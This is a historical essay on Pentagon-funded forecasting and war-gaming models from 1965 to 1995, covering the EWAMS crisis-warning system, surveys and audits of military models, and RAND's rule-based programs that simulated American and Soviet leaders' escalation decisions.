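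For that second purpose CACI built what it called an executive aid, a program that drew on three files of past crises. *Final Report of the Cross-National Crisis Indicators Project* (Hopple, 1978) describes them. The first covered 307 American crises between 1946 and 1976. The second recorded what the United States did and wanted in 101 crisis operations, and the third listed the management problems that came up in 41 crises. An official facing a new crisis could look up how the government had handled earlier ones. CACI made a matching set for the Soviet Union, with 386 crises that concerned Moscow between 1946 and 1975.

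By this count the United States had about ten crises a year. *The Anticipation of International Crises* (McClelland, 1976) names only ten episodes of high tension in the whole world between 1966 and 1975, including the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, the border clash between China and the Soviet Union, the India-Pakistan war of 1971 and the Cyprus crisis of 1974. McClelland thought that looking for one definition to cover every case was probably fruitless, because people had come to use "crisis" for any emergency they thought dangerous enough to act on.

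How often crises occur depends on how they are defined. They occur nearly every month under CACI's definition and about once a year under McClelland's. A probability of crisis means little unless the user knows which definition it is based on.

McClelland thought only three of his ten episodes, all in the Middle East, fitted the old Cold War pattern of superpower confrontation. He expected future trouble to come from civil wars, coups, regional quarrels and states that could no longer feed their people. This was a problem for any system that learned from past crises, because the next ones might be different. He wanted a global warning system, more ambitious than EWAMS, that would cover every kind of serious danger, including famine. He argued that the government could supply it by making nearly all its current intelligence public. But he conceded that guiding concepts for anticipating crises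 were "few and far between", and that a general war might break out without a series of crises before it.

### A session at the terminal

The first version of EWAMS, built in 1976, held data on nine countries and four historical crises. By early 1977 the system covered every country in the world, and late that year DARPA moved it from a commercial time-sharing service to a computer center of its own. Analysts used desktop terminals with screens, connected to a minicomputer by telephone line.

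Davies and Bell describe a session analyzing acts between the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe in 1968. The user types "crisis" to start the program and specifies that the analysis concerns a country and a region. The program offers a menu of regions that follow the divisions of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the user asks for a list of the countries in Eastern Europe. The user then enters the codes for the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, chooses acts in both directions, and asks for monthly figures from January to December 1968. The program finds 297 acts in its records.

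It then offers to forecast the probability of crisis, an option available only for monthly data. The user accepts and gets a table with one probability for each month. The probability is 65 percent for May 1968 and 23 percent for June. It is 65 percent again for August, when the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia, and 23 percent for September.

Next the user asks for graphs. One plots all acts, cooperative acts and hostile acts as three lines. Davies and Bell point out that total and hostile acts both rose several months before the invasion and peaked in August. The user can also add bar charts of the probabilities, compare raw counts with z-scores, and enlarge any graph.

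In another example, the user wants to know about Rhodesia. The program lets users define their own regions, so the user groups the United States, Britain, France and West Germany under the name "western". The program finds 115 acts by these countries toward Rhodesia between January 1975 and June 1978. The user then uses the text option to print the coder's one-sentence summaries of the more serious kinds of act, from demands to the use of force. Most are warnings from British and American officials. A guerrilla war was under way in Rhodesia, but from a search of this kind the user would learn of it only through what foreign ministers said about it.

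The text option was a strength of EWAMS. Unlike the planners who saw only a hamlet's letter grade, an EWAMS user could go from a peak on a graph to the reports behind it and decide whether they justified the alarm. But no menu showed the user how the program turned a count of hostile acts into a probability of 65 percent.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Davies and Bell say only that the probabilities came from "retrospective tests" of how a measure of conflict had moved during past crises. They do not say whether the builders held back any crises for validation, and they give no accuracy figures.

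Hopple's overview of the system lists hit, miss and false-alarm rates as feedback for improving the warnings, but doesn't give any of the rates. It describes the system's forecasts as short-range and retrospective. Hopple's own project coded reports from before Pearl Harbor, the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, the Korean War and the Cuban missile crisis. These cases could show whether hostile acts tend to increase before a crisis, but not how often they increase without a crisis following, because a crisis followed in every case.

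Czechoslovakia is weak evidence for the same reason, since it was already a known success when it became the demonstration. In 1973 Rubin had published graphs in which four of five measures rose months before the invasion, and had asked, without answering, whether such signals came early enough to be useful. The probabilities for 1968 don't answer that question either. An analyst who took May's 65 percent seriously would have been reassured by the lower figure in June, two months before the invasion. The August figure may also have come partly from reports of the invasion itself, which began on the night of August 20, in which case it was not a warning.

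The mixture of cases in a test can also make a system look far better than it is. Only about 8 of every 100 alarms from the warning system in the opening example were right. If its builders tested it on a collection of months in which half were crisis months, 90 of every 100 alarms would be right. Anyone who read a 65 percent probability on the screen needed to know how common crises were in the collection that had produced it.

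False alarms were a serious danger for EWAMS because it covered the whole world. Its list of 183 countries and other actors made 16,653 possible pairs. Most of these pairs hardly ever appeared in the news, but if the program had raised a false alarm for just 1 percent of them each month, the warning officers would have had about 167 to look into. Even by CACI's generous count, the United States had less than one real crisis a month.

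One forecast from the program is dated before the event. Duncan and Job, who also worked for DARPA, built a model that did not use news reports. Each day an analyst judged which of five conditions a pair of countries was in, from the most stable (1) to war (5). The model combined this judgment with the analyst's earlier estimates of how likely each change of condition was and how quickly it would happen. On March 11, 1978, the analyst put Israel and Syria in condition 2, and the model gave a 2.6 percent chance that they would be in condition 4 on March 15. Israel invaded southern Lebanon on the night of March 14, and the next day the analyst moved the pair to condition 4. The model then gave a 36 percent chance that Israel and Syria would be at war twelve days later, but they were not.

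One case is not enough to judge whether either number was a mistake, but this one shows that the model got all its information from the analyst. Its output could therefore reflect the crisis only after the analyst had noticed it.

### The warning center

EWAMS was meant for the officers who watched for signs of attack, especially those at the National Military Intelligence Center, the Defense Intelligence Agency's warning center. The agency had an early interest in the work because it and DARPA had monitored the contract for CACI's seminars. Davies and Bell report that the developers had extensive contact with the center's staff in 1977 and looked into combining EWAMS with systems that tracked military indicators.

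Analysts had already raised their main objection in the seminars, where they kept suggesting that CACI take its events from sources other than news reports, especially secret intelligence. An officer in a warning center read cables and intercepted messages all day, and would learn little from a count of stories in yesterday's newspaper. Rubin expected the formulas to work equally well on classified data and planned to try this. Participants also wanted the events sorted by issue, so that they could tell a quarrel over trade from one over troops.

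Hopple writes that the system was at first only a forecasting tool, and that the needs of potential users and a better understanding of the warning problem led the developers to add monitoring and information retrieval. By 1978 they presented it as three systems in one. Users evidently wanted to find past events quickly and see what was normal, and they could check these functions for themselves, which they could not do with the forecast probabilities.

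At the end of 1978, EWAMS had yet to be handed over or run in parallel with the warning center's regular work. The parallel run, on current events and without affecting any decision, would have been the first real test of its forecasts. In October 1978 DARPA had also hired a different company to study the design of a system for managing warning analysis. *Indications and Warning Analysis Management System (IWAMS)* (Clarkson, Krasno and Kidd, 1980) presented the result that March. The study suggests that DARPA did not think EWAMS met all the needs of warning analysts. No officer is known to have issued or withdrawn a warning because of an EWAMS probability.

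### The builders' defense and the decline

In Hopple's account, the system's warnings were meant to confirm or contradict signs from other sources and to suggest which situations to track. The builders did not claim that it could replace an analyst. Even an alarm that is usually wrong can serve that purpose. Rubin pointed out that national economic statistics help governments despite well-known faults, and that officials came to trust them only gradually. The comparison is only partly fair, because economists can check an unemployment figure against other surveys and tax records, while the builders of EWAMS had no second count of international hostility.

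In another defense, McClelland argued that the intelligence agencies had put far more effort into collecting information than into analyzing it, so much of it went to waste. Somebody had to decide every day which of thousands of reports mattered, and he thought scholars could help by working out principles for choosing. Counting unusual activity at least gives analysts a principle they can apply in the same way to every country.

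Rohde is more critical, arguing in the abstract on the Ford School of Public Policy page that the social scientists' enthusiasm for computing overshadowed their commitment to human agency. The user's guide gives the builders some support on this point, because the user chooses the countries, dates and measures, can refuse the probabilities, and can read the text behind the counts. Rohde's complaint that such systems substitute correlation for causes is harder to answer, because Hopple, a member of the program, largely agreed with it. He found no genuine theory of crisis and called the field "theoretically primitive", though he saw some progress. He also classed EWAMS as a system that associates or extrapolates.

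Rohde follows the work on EWAMS only to the early 1980s. Stephen Andriole, who had worked on the system's design, and Hopple later titled their history of the field *The Rise and Fall of Event Data*. Documents from the program's working years cannot explain why the Pentagon stopped paying for it, but they show how vulnerable its funding was. DARPA planned to develop the technology, test it and transfer it, so another office had to take over the cost. The obvious candidate already had better sources than *The New York Times*. The builders could have tried to win it over with a record of accurate forecasts, but in 1978 they had not yet begun the test that would produce one.

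A warning system is useful only if it includes the latest events, so people also had to keep reading newspapers and coding each event. Several groups still coded by hand in the 1980s, including one under Richard Beale at the National Security Council in the White House. According to the political scientist and event-data researcher Schrodt (2018), these efforts never came close to real-time coverage. The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, became the field's main supporter in the United States. DARPA returned to event data in 2007, when computer programs could do the coding (Schrodt 2012).

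## Who paid for the models, who checked them and who used them, 1965–1980

Charles McClelland began counting events at a university, and within a few years a consulting company, CACI, was presenting such counts to officers. Much of the Pentagon's social research also moved from universities to companies between 1965 and the mid-1970s. During the same period, scholars and government auditors began to examine the Pentagon's models as a group. Most of these were models of weapons and battles, but they depended on the same sponsors as TEMPER and EWAMS.

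### From campus to contractor

In 1964 the Army's Special Operations Research Office, based at American University in Washington, began recruiting scholars for Project Camelot. The Army wanted a general model of society that it could use to predict revolts in developing countries and find ways for governments to prevent them. It planned to spend about $1.5 million a year for three or four years.

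Camelot never produced a model. In the spring of 1965 an American anthropologist approached Chilean scholars about the project and hid the Army's role. Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist working in Santiago, had turned down an invitation that named the Army, and he told colleagues about it. Chilean newspapers and legislators accused the United States of planning to interfere in their country, and the charge was easy to believe because American troops had landed in the Dominican Republic that April. McNamara canceled the project on July 8. In August President Johnson told the State Department to review government-funded research abroad.

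The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz, who edited a 1967 book on Project Camelot, found that the participants did not think of themselves as spies. Many hoped to educate the Army and to do basic research on a scale no university could afford. Horowitz complained that Camelot's neutral scientific language hid an assumption that revolutions were bad. The Army had shaped the work by choosing the question, long before there were any results.

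As protests against the Vietnam War grew, universities gave up some of their military research. American University cut its ties with the research office in 1969, and the American Institutes for Research, a nonprofit contractor, took over the work. That November Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Pentagon from paying for research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". Its sponsor, the Senate majority leader Mike Mansfield, wanted civilian agencies to pay for basic science. A year later Congress softened the rule to require only that the secretary of defense find a potential relationship. Program managers still had reason to prefer projects that promised a usable product, which companies could offer more easily than professors.

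### A survey of 132 models

In 1970 and 1971 ARPA paid for a survey of the models the Pentagon already had. Martin Shubik, a Yale economist on leave at RAND, and Garry Brewer, a RAND social scientist, ran it with the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government agencies for Congress. They identified about 450 active models and sent a 70-page questionnaire about 135 of them to the people who knew each one best (Shubik and Brewer 1972, *Models, Simulations, and Games*). The 132 usable replies took an average of ten and a half hours each to write. The sample favored the Army and included several of the larger or more heavily used models, so it may make the whole inventory look better than it was.

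The armed forces had built 59 of the models, for-profit companies 37, nonprofit organizations 29 and universities only 7. The Mansfield Amendment was too recent to explain much of that imbalance. Weapons evaluation was the main purpose of 59 models, and 38 dealt with the size and makeup of forces. Only one was mainly about politics, diplomacy or international relations. Neither the State Department nor the National Security Council had directly paid for any of the models.

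Reported development costs came to about $32 million, but some 30 respondents gave no clear figure. Only about a fifth of all respondents were confident of their own model's total cost, although they knew that the House Appropriations Committee had prompted the question. Shubik and Brewer estimated that the entire inventory cost $130–140 million. A senior political game at the Pentagon seldom cost more than $10,000, apart from the players' time. All political and diplomatic gaming in the country cost at most $2 million a year, little more than the Army had planned to spend on Camelot alone. Most of the money therefore went to models that senior officials hardly saw.

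How sponsors awarded money also affected what people built. Shubik and Brewer noticed that a budget of $200,000–300,000 seemed especially easy to get, so a builder did better to propose two models at that price than one at twice the price. Some families of models survived for years as separately funded parts, many of which were small additions to the same work.

According to the replies, checking was poor. About 45 percent of the models had never had a sensitivity test, in which someone changes an input to see how much the result changes. For 29 percent, respondents either reported no attempt to validate the data or could not say whether there had been one. Only 24 of the 132 models would generally have been easy to move to another office and run there, and an independent critic would have needed to do at least that. Secrecy was a poor excuse, because 72 percent of the models were unclassified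 when the input data were left out.

Outside review depended heavily on which service owned the model:

| Owner | Outside review | No outside review | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 36 | 15 | 8 |
| Navy | 21 | 13 | 2 |
| Air Force | 5 | 18 | 3 |
| Other defense offices | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 65 | 53 | 14 |

The Army did better partly because it had recently set up a temporary committee to review its models. Shubik and Brewer also report that review was declining, since 50 percent of the models from 1971–72 had not been reviewed, compared with 23 percent of those from 1966–67. This is weak evidence of a decline, because the newer models had had less time to be reviewed.

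About 57 percent of respondents thought outside review boards would be harmful or highly harmful, and only one thought they would be highly useful. Critics argued that no panel could study a model deeply enough to be worth the time. Many said they could do all the necessary reviewing themselves, which Shubik and Brewer doubted.

### Did anyone use them?

Respondents to Shubik and Brewer's survey reported at least one briefing for 61 models and none for 15, and they did not know about the other 56. The share without a briefing could therefore be from 11 to 54 percent, and it was about 20 percent among the models whose history respondents knew. These figures don't support Shubik and Brewer's conclusion that about half the models had not led to a single briefing. The survey does show that the people responsible for many models had no record of what became of the results.

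When there was a briefing, the audience was typically one or a few colonels or generals who worked on studies, and the questionnaire could not show what they did with the information. Shubik and Brewer suspected that a single senior-level game or a vivid talk by a well-known strategist might have influenced policy more than most multimillion-dollar models, but added that perhaps neither made any difference.

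The Joint Chiefs' *Catalog of War Gaming and Military Simulation Models* (Walther 1975) describes 152 models, of which 2 were political-military simulations. Only about half of the models in the previous edition remained. This suggests rapid turnover, but each office decided which of its models to list, so some omitted models may still have been in use. The catalog was supposed to cover models in current use, but its first entry, a missile defense model, gives its frequency of use as "Currently not being used". The Pentagon ran another model, of nuclear exchanges between two powers, several hundred times a year.

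### Brewer's list of faults

In June 1973 Brewer presented the survey's findings to the Military Operations Research Society, whose members did this kind of work, and published them as *Summary Report of a Survey of Models, Simulations, and Games* (1974). That October he turned to forecasting at a conference on international relations. *Gaming* (Brewer 1974) described several "pathologies" that spoiled games and models as tools for thinking about the future.

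One problem was devotion to a method. Jay Forrester of MIT had some success modeling an electric company, and he and others later applied the same technique to the entire world. Another problem was confusion about what a game's organizers had observed. When a few people play the part of a government, the organizers see how individuals reason, but Brewer saw little basis for treating this as evidence of how a large bureaucracy behaves. He thought several popular kinds of free-form game had this fault.

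The games' simplifications also made the future look too manageable. Players used resources more efficiently than real governments could, and designers often left out the slow institutions that would have hindered them. Many designers gave both sides matching forces, which could badly mislead negotiators. If both superpowers withdrew a division from central Europe, the Soviet one would move from Poland across a border, while the American one would end up about 4,000 miles away. Equal cuts would therefore leave the two sides in very different positions if a war began.

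Computer models posed a further problem because their builders had written a scenario into the program. If the documentation was poor, users could not find out what kind of war or crisis the builders had imagined, so they had to accept or reject the result as a whole. Brewer concluded that games were better for exploring what might happen than for forecasting a single outcome.

Brewer's most serious charge was that officials seemed to use many working models to justify choices they had already made on other grounds. He gave no American case to prove it, but he did cite games at Japan's Total War Research Institute before Pearl Harbor as an example of games that served advocacy.

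In 1979 Brewer and Shubik expanded the criticism in a book, *The War Game*, arguing that the military's models had multiplied without the professional standards needed to judge them, and that the main problem was how institutions ordered, managed and used them. Like the survey, the book called for outside review and more research into the basis of the models. Both men worked in this field and might have gained from more research funding, so their case for more research deserves a little more caution than their count of what was missing.

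### GAO's audit of 1980

The Defense Department estimated that it spent about $250 million a year on quantitative studies. GAO's *Models, Data, and War* (1980) examined how well these studies could answer questions such as what forces NATO needed. The auditors reviewed more than 900 technical reports and articles and interviewed officials and contractors. They concentrated on large computer models of a war in Europe.

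GAO borrowed a distinction from Ralph Strauch, a RAND statistician, between problems that have a well-defined mathematical form and "squishy" problems that don't. An artillery officer who knows a gun's elevation and muzzle velocity can calculate where the shell will land, using equations from physics that anyone can test. Deciding what forces NATO needs is a squishy problem. Two competent analysts may write different equations for it and reach opposite conclusions, and no experiment can settle who is right. A model can still help officials think, provided they can see which parts rest on science and which on the builder's judgment.

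One combat model left out the effects of weather on the ground because they would apply to both sides alike. But bad weather that slows an attacker also gives the defender time to bring up more troops, so equal effects on movement can change who wins. The same model ended battles with "breakpoints", the percentage of casualties at which each side gives up. Suppose both sides have lost 25 percent of their troops. If the user has set the attacker's breakpoint at 20 percent and the defender's at 30, the attack fails. If the two numbers are swapped, the defender retreats. A study that GAO quotes found that the theory behind breakpoints conflicted with the available data on how battles end.

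Analysts also lacked good data on combat. No single source held the data on weapons, so they collected them from laboratories, arsenals and intelligence agencies, and sometimes relied on an expert's guess. Nobody could say with authority how a weapon's crew would divide its fire among different kinds of target, although the results of one major model were sensitive to this. GAO judged the scientific understanding of conventional war to be "in a relatively primitive state". It wanted historical research and field experiments to come first, and asked the Joint Chiefs to lead the effort to improve that understanding.

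GAO also found basic failures in maintaining the models. The office of the secretary of defense was using a heavily revised version of a model called LULEJIAN, and the only record of the changes was one analyst's personal notes. Errors also went unnoticed in documented models. In a model called ATLAS, documented in 1969, and in a successor from 1971, the air support that each side gave its ground troops canceled itself out in the mathematics, so it had no effect on the battle. Both models were running, but nobody spotted the error until an appraisal in 1973.

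The Defense Department replied in September 1979 that its existing management was satisfactory. It said GAO was wrong that top officials depended heavily on particular models, because officials above a study's director seldom saw a model's inner workings. The director decided how far to trust the results, and only the study went to higher officials. The department added that a directive already required every study to document its assumptions, models and data.

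GAO agreed that studies, rather than models, reached senior officials. This part of the reply is a good answer to the fear that computers were making decisions, but it makes the problem of hidden assumptions worse. If only the study director looked inside the model, the officials above received a conclusion without seeing the judgments behind it. The notes on LULEJIAN show how little the directive achieved when nobody enforced it.

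GAO and the Defense Department also disagreed about whether to prescribe common models. Each service planned its forces with its own models and data, and GAO argued that nobody could then tell whether two recommendations differed because of the facts or because of the models. The department wanted its offices to be free to choose a method when no standard one existed. GAO was right that a shared model makes disagreements easier to trace, but a mistake in a shared model affects everyone who uses it. If every service had relied on ATLAS, all of them would have planned as if air support were useless.

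### Capture or neglect?

The survey and the audit give good evidence that the offices that owned the models controlled how others judged them. That control is enough to count as institutional capture, but there is very little evidence that sponsors distorted the results.

The charge that models were bent to give the answers sponsors wanted rests mainly on Brewer's remark about models built after decisions had been made, and on Shubik and Brewer's point that a builder could support almost any view by choosing convenient guesses about the circumstances of a war. The second point shows that manipulation was possible, but neither names a sponsor who demanded a particular answer from an American model. GAO said that it meant no criticism of specific decisions. The survey could hardly have uncovered manipulation, because most respondents were the models' users, builders, sponsors and caretakers.

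Several of the survey's results are better explained by neglect than by sponsors protecting their models. If sponsors had been shielding valuable models from critics, the expensive ones should have had fewer outside reviews, but Shubik and Brewer found no significant link between cost and review. Only one of the seven models meant for research or experiment had been reviewed, though these had the least to do with buying weapons. The smaller models were the cheapest to test for sensitivity, yet they were less likely than medium-sized ones to have been tested. An opponent of buying attack aircraft could have exploited the error in ATLAS, but GAO reports no sign that anyone did.

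Outsiders rarely checked the models, largely because contracts usually paid for a model and a set of results and hardly ever for an independent review. Maintenance had a similar problem outside defense, where a developer of a federal welfare model told GAO that agencies were eager to use its estimates but that money for upkeep and documentation was very hard to get. Shubik and Brewer found that research had such a bad reputation that sponsors could scarcely admit to paying for it, and the Mansfield Amendment probably made this worse. The Joint War Games Agency was unusual in paying for an outside evaluation of TEMPER.

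But most respondents opposed outside review when someone else proposed it, which neglect cannot explain. They reasonably worried about finding qualified reviewers, but the Army's committee had already shown that it could be done. Model builders also had little to gain from criticism. Shubik and Brewer quote a colleague's half-joking definition of validation as "a happy customer", and ask whether the ultimate validation is then another contract. A sponsor who is happy with a model because it supports a budget request may never ask for a second opinion.

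The Pentagon's response to repeated warnings is stronger evidence of capture. In 1973 GAO reported from its analysis of the questionnaire that many models needed better data, and it recommended regular independent reviews. In 1980 it found that the department still had no standing arrangement for them. The department replied that it had already identified the deficiencies the audit criticized. By then officials knew about the lack of checking and still left the offices that owned the models to judge them.

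Later in the 1980s, GAO's *DOD Simulations* recommended that the secretary of defense consider requiring a validation statement with every report of simulation results. GAO eventually closed that recommendation as not implemented, although the Army was working on a program to accredit its simulations. In a 1991 RAND paper on military modeling, Davis and Blumenthal warned that the Defense Department was becoming critically dependent on combat models, many of which rested on "a base of sand".

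## Programs that played American and Soviet leaders, 1979–1995

In 1979, while GAO was auditing the Pentagon's combat models, the Defense Department asked for a method that would combine political-military games with analytic models. RAND took on the work and, from April 1980, built a system in which programs could replace the people who played the American and Soviet leaders. The system could run as an all-computer simulation or as a man-machine simulation, with people in one of the roles. Analysts could read and change the rules by which the simulated leaders decided whether to fight on, use nuclear weapons or make peace.

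### What was wrong with human games

The request grew out of discontent with how Americans studied nuclear war. In a 1978 article based partly on work at RAND, Fritz Ermarth argued that American doctrine aimed to deter war by threatening catastrophic damage, while Soviet doctrine also aimed to survive a nuclear war and defeat the main enemy. Yet American analysts compared the two sides largely by calculating missile duels. Ermarth thought that Soviet planners paid more attention to timing, deception and whether their command posts would survive. That year he and others discussed the problem at a meeting of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, and the board recommended research into new methods. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon's director of net assessment, led the effort.

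Political-military games covered much of what the missile duels left out, such as allies who refuse to let their bases be used. But in *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center* (1983), Davis and Winnefeld call them slow, narrow, undisciplined and unreproducible. A typical game followed one scenario, and its organizers seldom documented it properly or had time to run it again with one thing changed. Players lost interest after a few repetitions and disliked working under many constraints. Few people knew enough to play the Soviet leadership.

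Davis and Winnefeld acknowledge that games could prepare people well. Admiral Chester Nimitz said that, because of prewar games at the Naval War College, nothing major in the Pacific war surprised him except Japan's suicide pilots. But players learned little from a single game about what would have happened in other circumstances. RAND wanted to keep the game's structure and have programs replay it under many different assumptions.

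### The agents

RAND simulated the world with four programs it called agents. The Red Agent made the Soviet Union's decisions, and the Blue Agent made those of the United States. The Scenario Agent, later renamed the Green Agent, handled other countries. It determined whether a country would lend a superpower its bases, ask for help or send troops, based on the role the analyst had assigned that country, such as reliable or reluctant ally. The Force Agent kept track of military forces worldwide, computed the results of combat and ran the simulation's clock.

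The Red and Blue Agents each contained a chain of command. A model of the national leadership chose a war plan, and models of the military commands, down to single theaters such as central Europe, carried it out. Each plan was a program with branches for different events. The leadership model then stayed idle until something contradicted the plan's assumptions, such as a new kind of enemy attack.

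In TEMPER, simulated governments had misjudged one another partly because of random errors. RAND's simulated leaders could be wrong because they had a mistaken model of their opponent. The Red Agent had its own model of the United States, called Red's Blue, and could test a plan by simulating the war against it, but the real Blue Agent might behave quite differently. RAND did not let Red's Blue look ahead in the same way, because Red would then have had to model Blue modeling Red, and so on without end.

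### How an analyst wrote an Ivan

RAND called each version of the Soviet leadership an "Ivan" and each version of the American leadership a "Sam". *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986) explains how to make one. The analyst began with a short essay on the leader's outlook, then filled in a checklist of traits, such as willingness to take risks and to use nuclear weapons. Next the analyst sketched what the leader would expect to happen in a war. A table of 17 levels of conflict, from preparations to invade Iran up to intercontinental nuclear war, showed which moves up or down this leader might make. The analyst then wrote down a few guiding principles before starting on the rules.

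The main example, Ivan K, models an opportunistic Soviet leader who will invade Iran if he sees a chance but does not intend to start a war in Europe. He is strongly averse to nuclear war, but would be willing to fight one he thought inevitable. Sam 5 models an American leader who would use a few nuclear weapons to show resolve, and would regard a general nuclear war in Europe as the failure of his strategy.

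One reviewer called Ivan K "mealy-mouthed" and unlike any real Soviet leader the United States would meet in a crisis. Other reviewers found the model very realistic. Davis and colleagues concluded that the system needed several Ivans. An analyst who disagreed with Ivan K could then write another Ivan, without everyone having to agree on a compromise. Davis and colleagues refused to call their models expert systems, the usual name for programs that copy a specialist's rules, because there were no real experts on how superpowers fight each other.

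This was a more honest way to treat uncertainty than TEMPER's single formula for every government, but no one could say how likely each Ivan was. If a strategy worked against three Ivans and failed against a fourth, an official had to guess how much weight to give the fourth. An analyst with a favorite strategy could also test it only against the Ivans it beat.

For the project, RAND developed Rand-Abel, a programming language that reads almost like English. Under one of Ivan K's rules, if the Soviet Union is fighting in Southwest Asia and the American rapid deployment force begins to move, the program treats the move as a warning of war with the United States there. Each prototype leader took about 4,000 lines of code. Analysts with modest programming skills could change the important rules themselves, and the program recorded the reasons for its decisions in a log.

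### From Iran to a nuclear decision

The example below follows an Ivan from the invasion of Iran to a choice about nuclear war. Davis and colleagues print only samples of their rules, so the example combines Ivan K's rules for judging a situation with the decision table of an unnamed Ivan. The events and numbers are invented.

In one simulated war, Soviet troops enter Iran. The program playing the Soviet Union has six versions of "Red's Blue", its model of the United States. It assumes that it faces the mildest, Blue 1, a slow and indecisive America that might back down. The United States fights anyway, and the war spreads to Europe. A few days later the program detects NATO preparing to use nuclear weapons there. If it still assumes Blue 1 at that point, a rule switches it to Blue 3, which will follow NATO's plans to the limit, including an all-out nuclear attack. If the preparations had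 pointed to a nuclear war beyond Europe, the program would have switched to Blue 6, the worst case.

NATO then fires a few nuclear weapons as a demonstration. This upsets the current war plan, so the leadership model has to choose again. It first grades the war in Europe, based on the worse of two measures: the ground war and the ratio of Soviet to NATO nuclear forces in Europe. "Goals met" requires that the army has reached its goals and that the ratio is at least 2.0. "Progress" requires an advancing army and a ratio of at least 1.5. (Ivan K's printed rule is for a more general nuclear war in Europe, so applying it here is an assumption.) The army is advancing and the ratio is 1.6, so the grade is "progress".

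The program also grades the rest of the world "marginal", because there is fighting at sea, and the prospects good. Under Ivan K's rule, the risks are high if there is warning of further escalation and striking second would shift the balance of intercontinental weapons by as much as 50 percent. In this example the shift would be 20 percent, and the program grades the risks "marginal".

The program looks up these grades in the table for a war at this stage. The lines that matter, merged and in plain words, are:

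| War in Europe | Rest of the world | Prospects | Risks | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals met | Any | Any | Any | End the war | None |
| Progress | Good or marginal | Good | Low or marginal | Go no further than demonstrative nuclear strikes | General use of tactical nuclear weapons in Europe |

This Ivan therefore first looks for a way to win without escalating. Some American interpreters of Soviet doctrine expected Moscow to answer even a demonstrative nuclear strike with full-scale nuclear use. Ivan K's principles would also allow escalation here, because they treat such strikes as an unstable or foolish level of war.

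The program now picks a war plan for each theater and tests it by running the war forward against Blue 3. The plan fails if, for example, the test shows that American reinforcements arriving by sea will turn the battle. The program then tries other ways of fighting at the same level, followed by more modest aims. If none passes, it moves to its second choice, general nuclear use in Europe, and tests plans for that. If those also fail, it notifies a human operator.

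A small change in the numbers can decide whether the war ends. Suppose the Soviet army had already reached all its goals when NATO fired. With a nuclear ratio of 2.0, the grade is "goals met" and the program ends the war whatever the risks. With a ratio of 1.9, the grade drops to "progress" and the program continues the war. Davis and colleagues concede that a realistic rule would depend less on ratios and more on what each side's nuclear forces could still do. The cutoff has the same kind of effect as the rounding lines in the Hamlet Evaluation System, but anyone who read Ivan K's rules could see and dispute it.

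### What the builders learned

RAND made its first trial runs in 1982 with an interim version of its system. The runs simulated a war that began with a Soviet invasion of Southwest Asia, spread to Europe and escalated to an intercontinental nuclear exchange, though most of the work went into the first stage. Pentagon studies usually started from a given scenario, but RAND's system generated the scenario from the analysts' assumptions. Analysts who wanted to study a particular war had to find assumptions that would produce it, and some at RAND called the system an "assumptions trap". In *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis*, Bennett and Davis (1984) reported that the prototype had also raised very challenging issues in using people and machines together.

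RAND's staff learned about human decision-making by holding small seminar games, in which some players had years of policymaking experience, and by watching several government games. Davis and colleagues concluded that players discussed escalation in much simpler terms than people often assumed. In their view, teams that thought they used much of the detailed information available when deciding to escalate were deceiving themselves. The staff also found that a simple decision tree captured much of a leader's grand strategy. This helps explain how a program with a few high-level grades could resemble a group of officials. But governments may reason more carefully than players in a game.

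Writing Red Agents also changed how their builders saw NATO's strategy. In *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents*, a 1988 talk, Davis (1989) used them to assess flexible response, NATO's policy of answering an attack at whatever level it thought necessary, including the first use of nuclear weapons. Davis said that the rigor needed to write the rules could change fundamental perceptions of escalation and de-escalation. Another example, a comparison of Soviet plans for attacking central Europe, showed how much the results depended on strategy, which most combat simulations buried in their input data. Davis saw "even revolutionary" potential in the method. These were insights into the builders' own arguments, and nothing Soviet leaders had done confirmed them.

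### What the Ivans could not show

Davis and colleagues wrote that a leadership model's predictions could not be validated, even in principle. In *Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Gaming and Simulation*, Davis (1988) described a field with no acknowledged experts or experimental data.

The models also left out most of the cases for which there was some evidence. They did not cover peacetime decisions or, apart from the Cuban missile crisis, the kinds of crisis that had occurred since 1945. They omitted the personal and domestic pressures on leaders, which Davis and colleagues admit can dominate ordinary crises. These limits were sensible for a tool meant to compare forces and strategies in a very large war, but they meant that an analyst could not have fairly tested Ivan K on the invasion of Czechoslovakia.

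Davis and colleagues proposed that, instead of validating the models, analysts test whether they usually performed as well as experienced human teams, used the variables that experienced officials thought important, decided in a way that reviewers found realistic, and helped analysts sharpen their arguments. In 1986 they judged that the prototypes had passed every test except the comparison with human teams, and called their conclusions "inherently and unabashedly subjective".

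The builders thus chose the tests and judged the results. Agreement with American officials could show only that an Ivan behaved as Americans expected Soviet leaders to behave, and CACI's seminars had the same weakness. Davis and colleagues had a good reply to people who thought the exercise pointless. Planners who refuse to model an opponent still rely on some picture of him, and it may be wrong, as Stalin's picture of Hitler was in 1941. A written Ivan gives critics something definite to attack. This justifies using Ivans to expose assumptions, which was much of what RAND wanted from them, but not to forecast what Moscow would do.

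### What the Pentagon kept

As of April 1986, nobody had used the leadership models in an applied study. RAND had hoped for a permanent strategy center inside the government, and in 1983 Davis and Winnefeld expected that the Pentagon could decide on one in about two years. Officials instead received the software, which RAND named the RAND Strategy Assessment System (RSAS) and issued in numbered releases. Release 3.0 included two leadership models for each side.

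Later publications covered the military commands. In *Representing Operational Strategies and Command-Control in the RAND Strategy Assessment System (RSAS)*, Davis and Howe (1990) criticized defense models for concentrating on how weapons interact and neglecting strategy and command. They described war plans that made decisions in place of theater commanders, such as how many main sectors to attack and which ones.

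A division of the Joint Staff that assessed military capabilities tried the system alongside its own models. *Adapting the RAND Strategy Assessment System to Force Assessment Studies* (Howe, Shlapak and Jones, 1991) reports that the system "proved valuable" for many of the division's assessments, partly because of the war plans. One purpose of the trial was to show that RAND could calibrate the system's results to those of the models and games the division already used. Matching results reassure an office that has to explain its numbers, but they do not validate either model, since both may be wrong.

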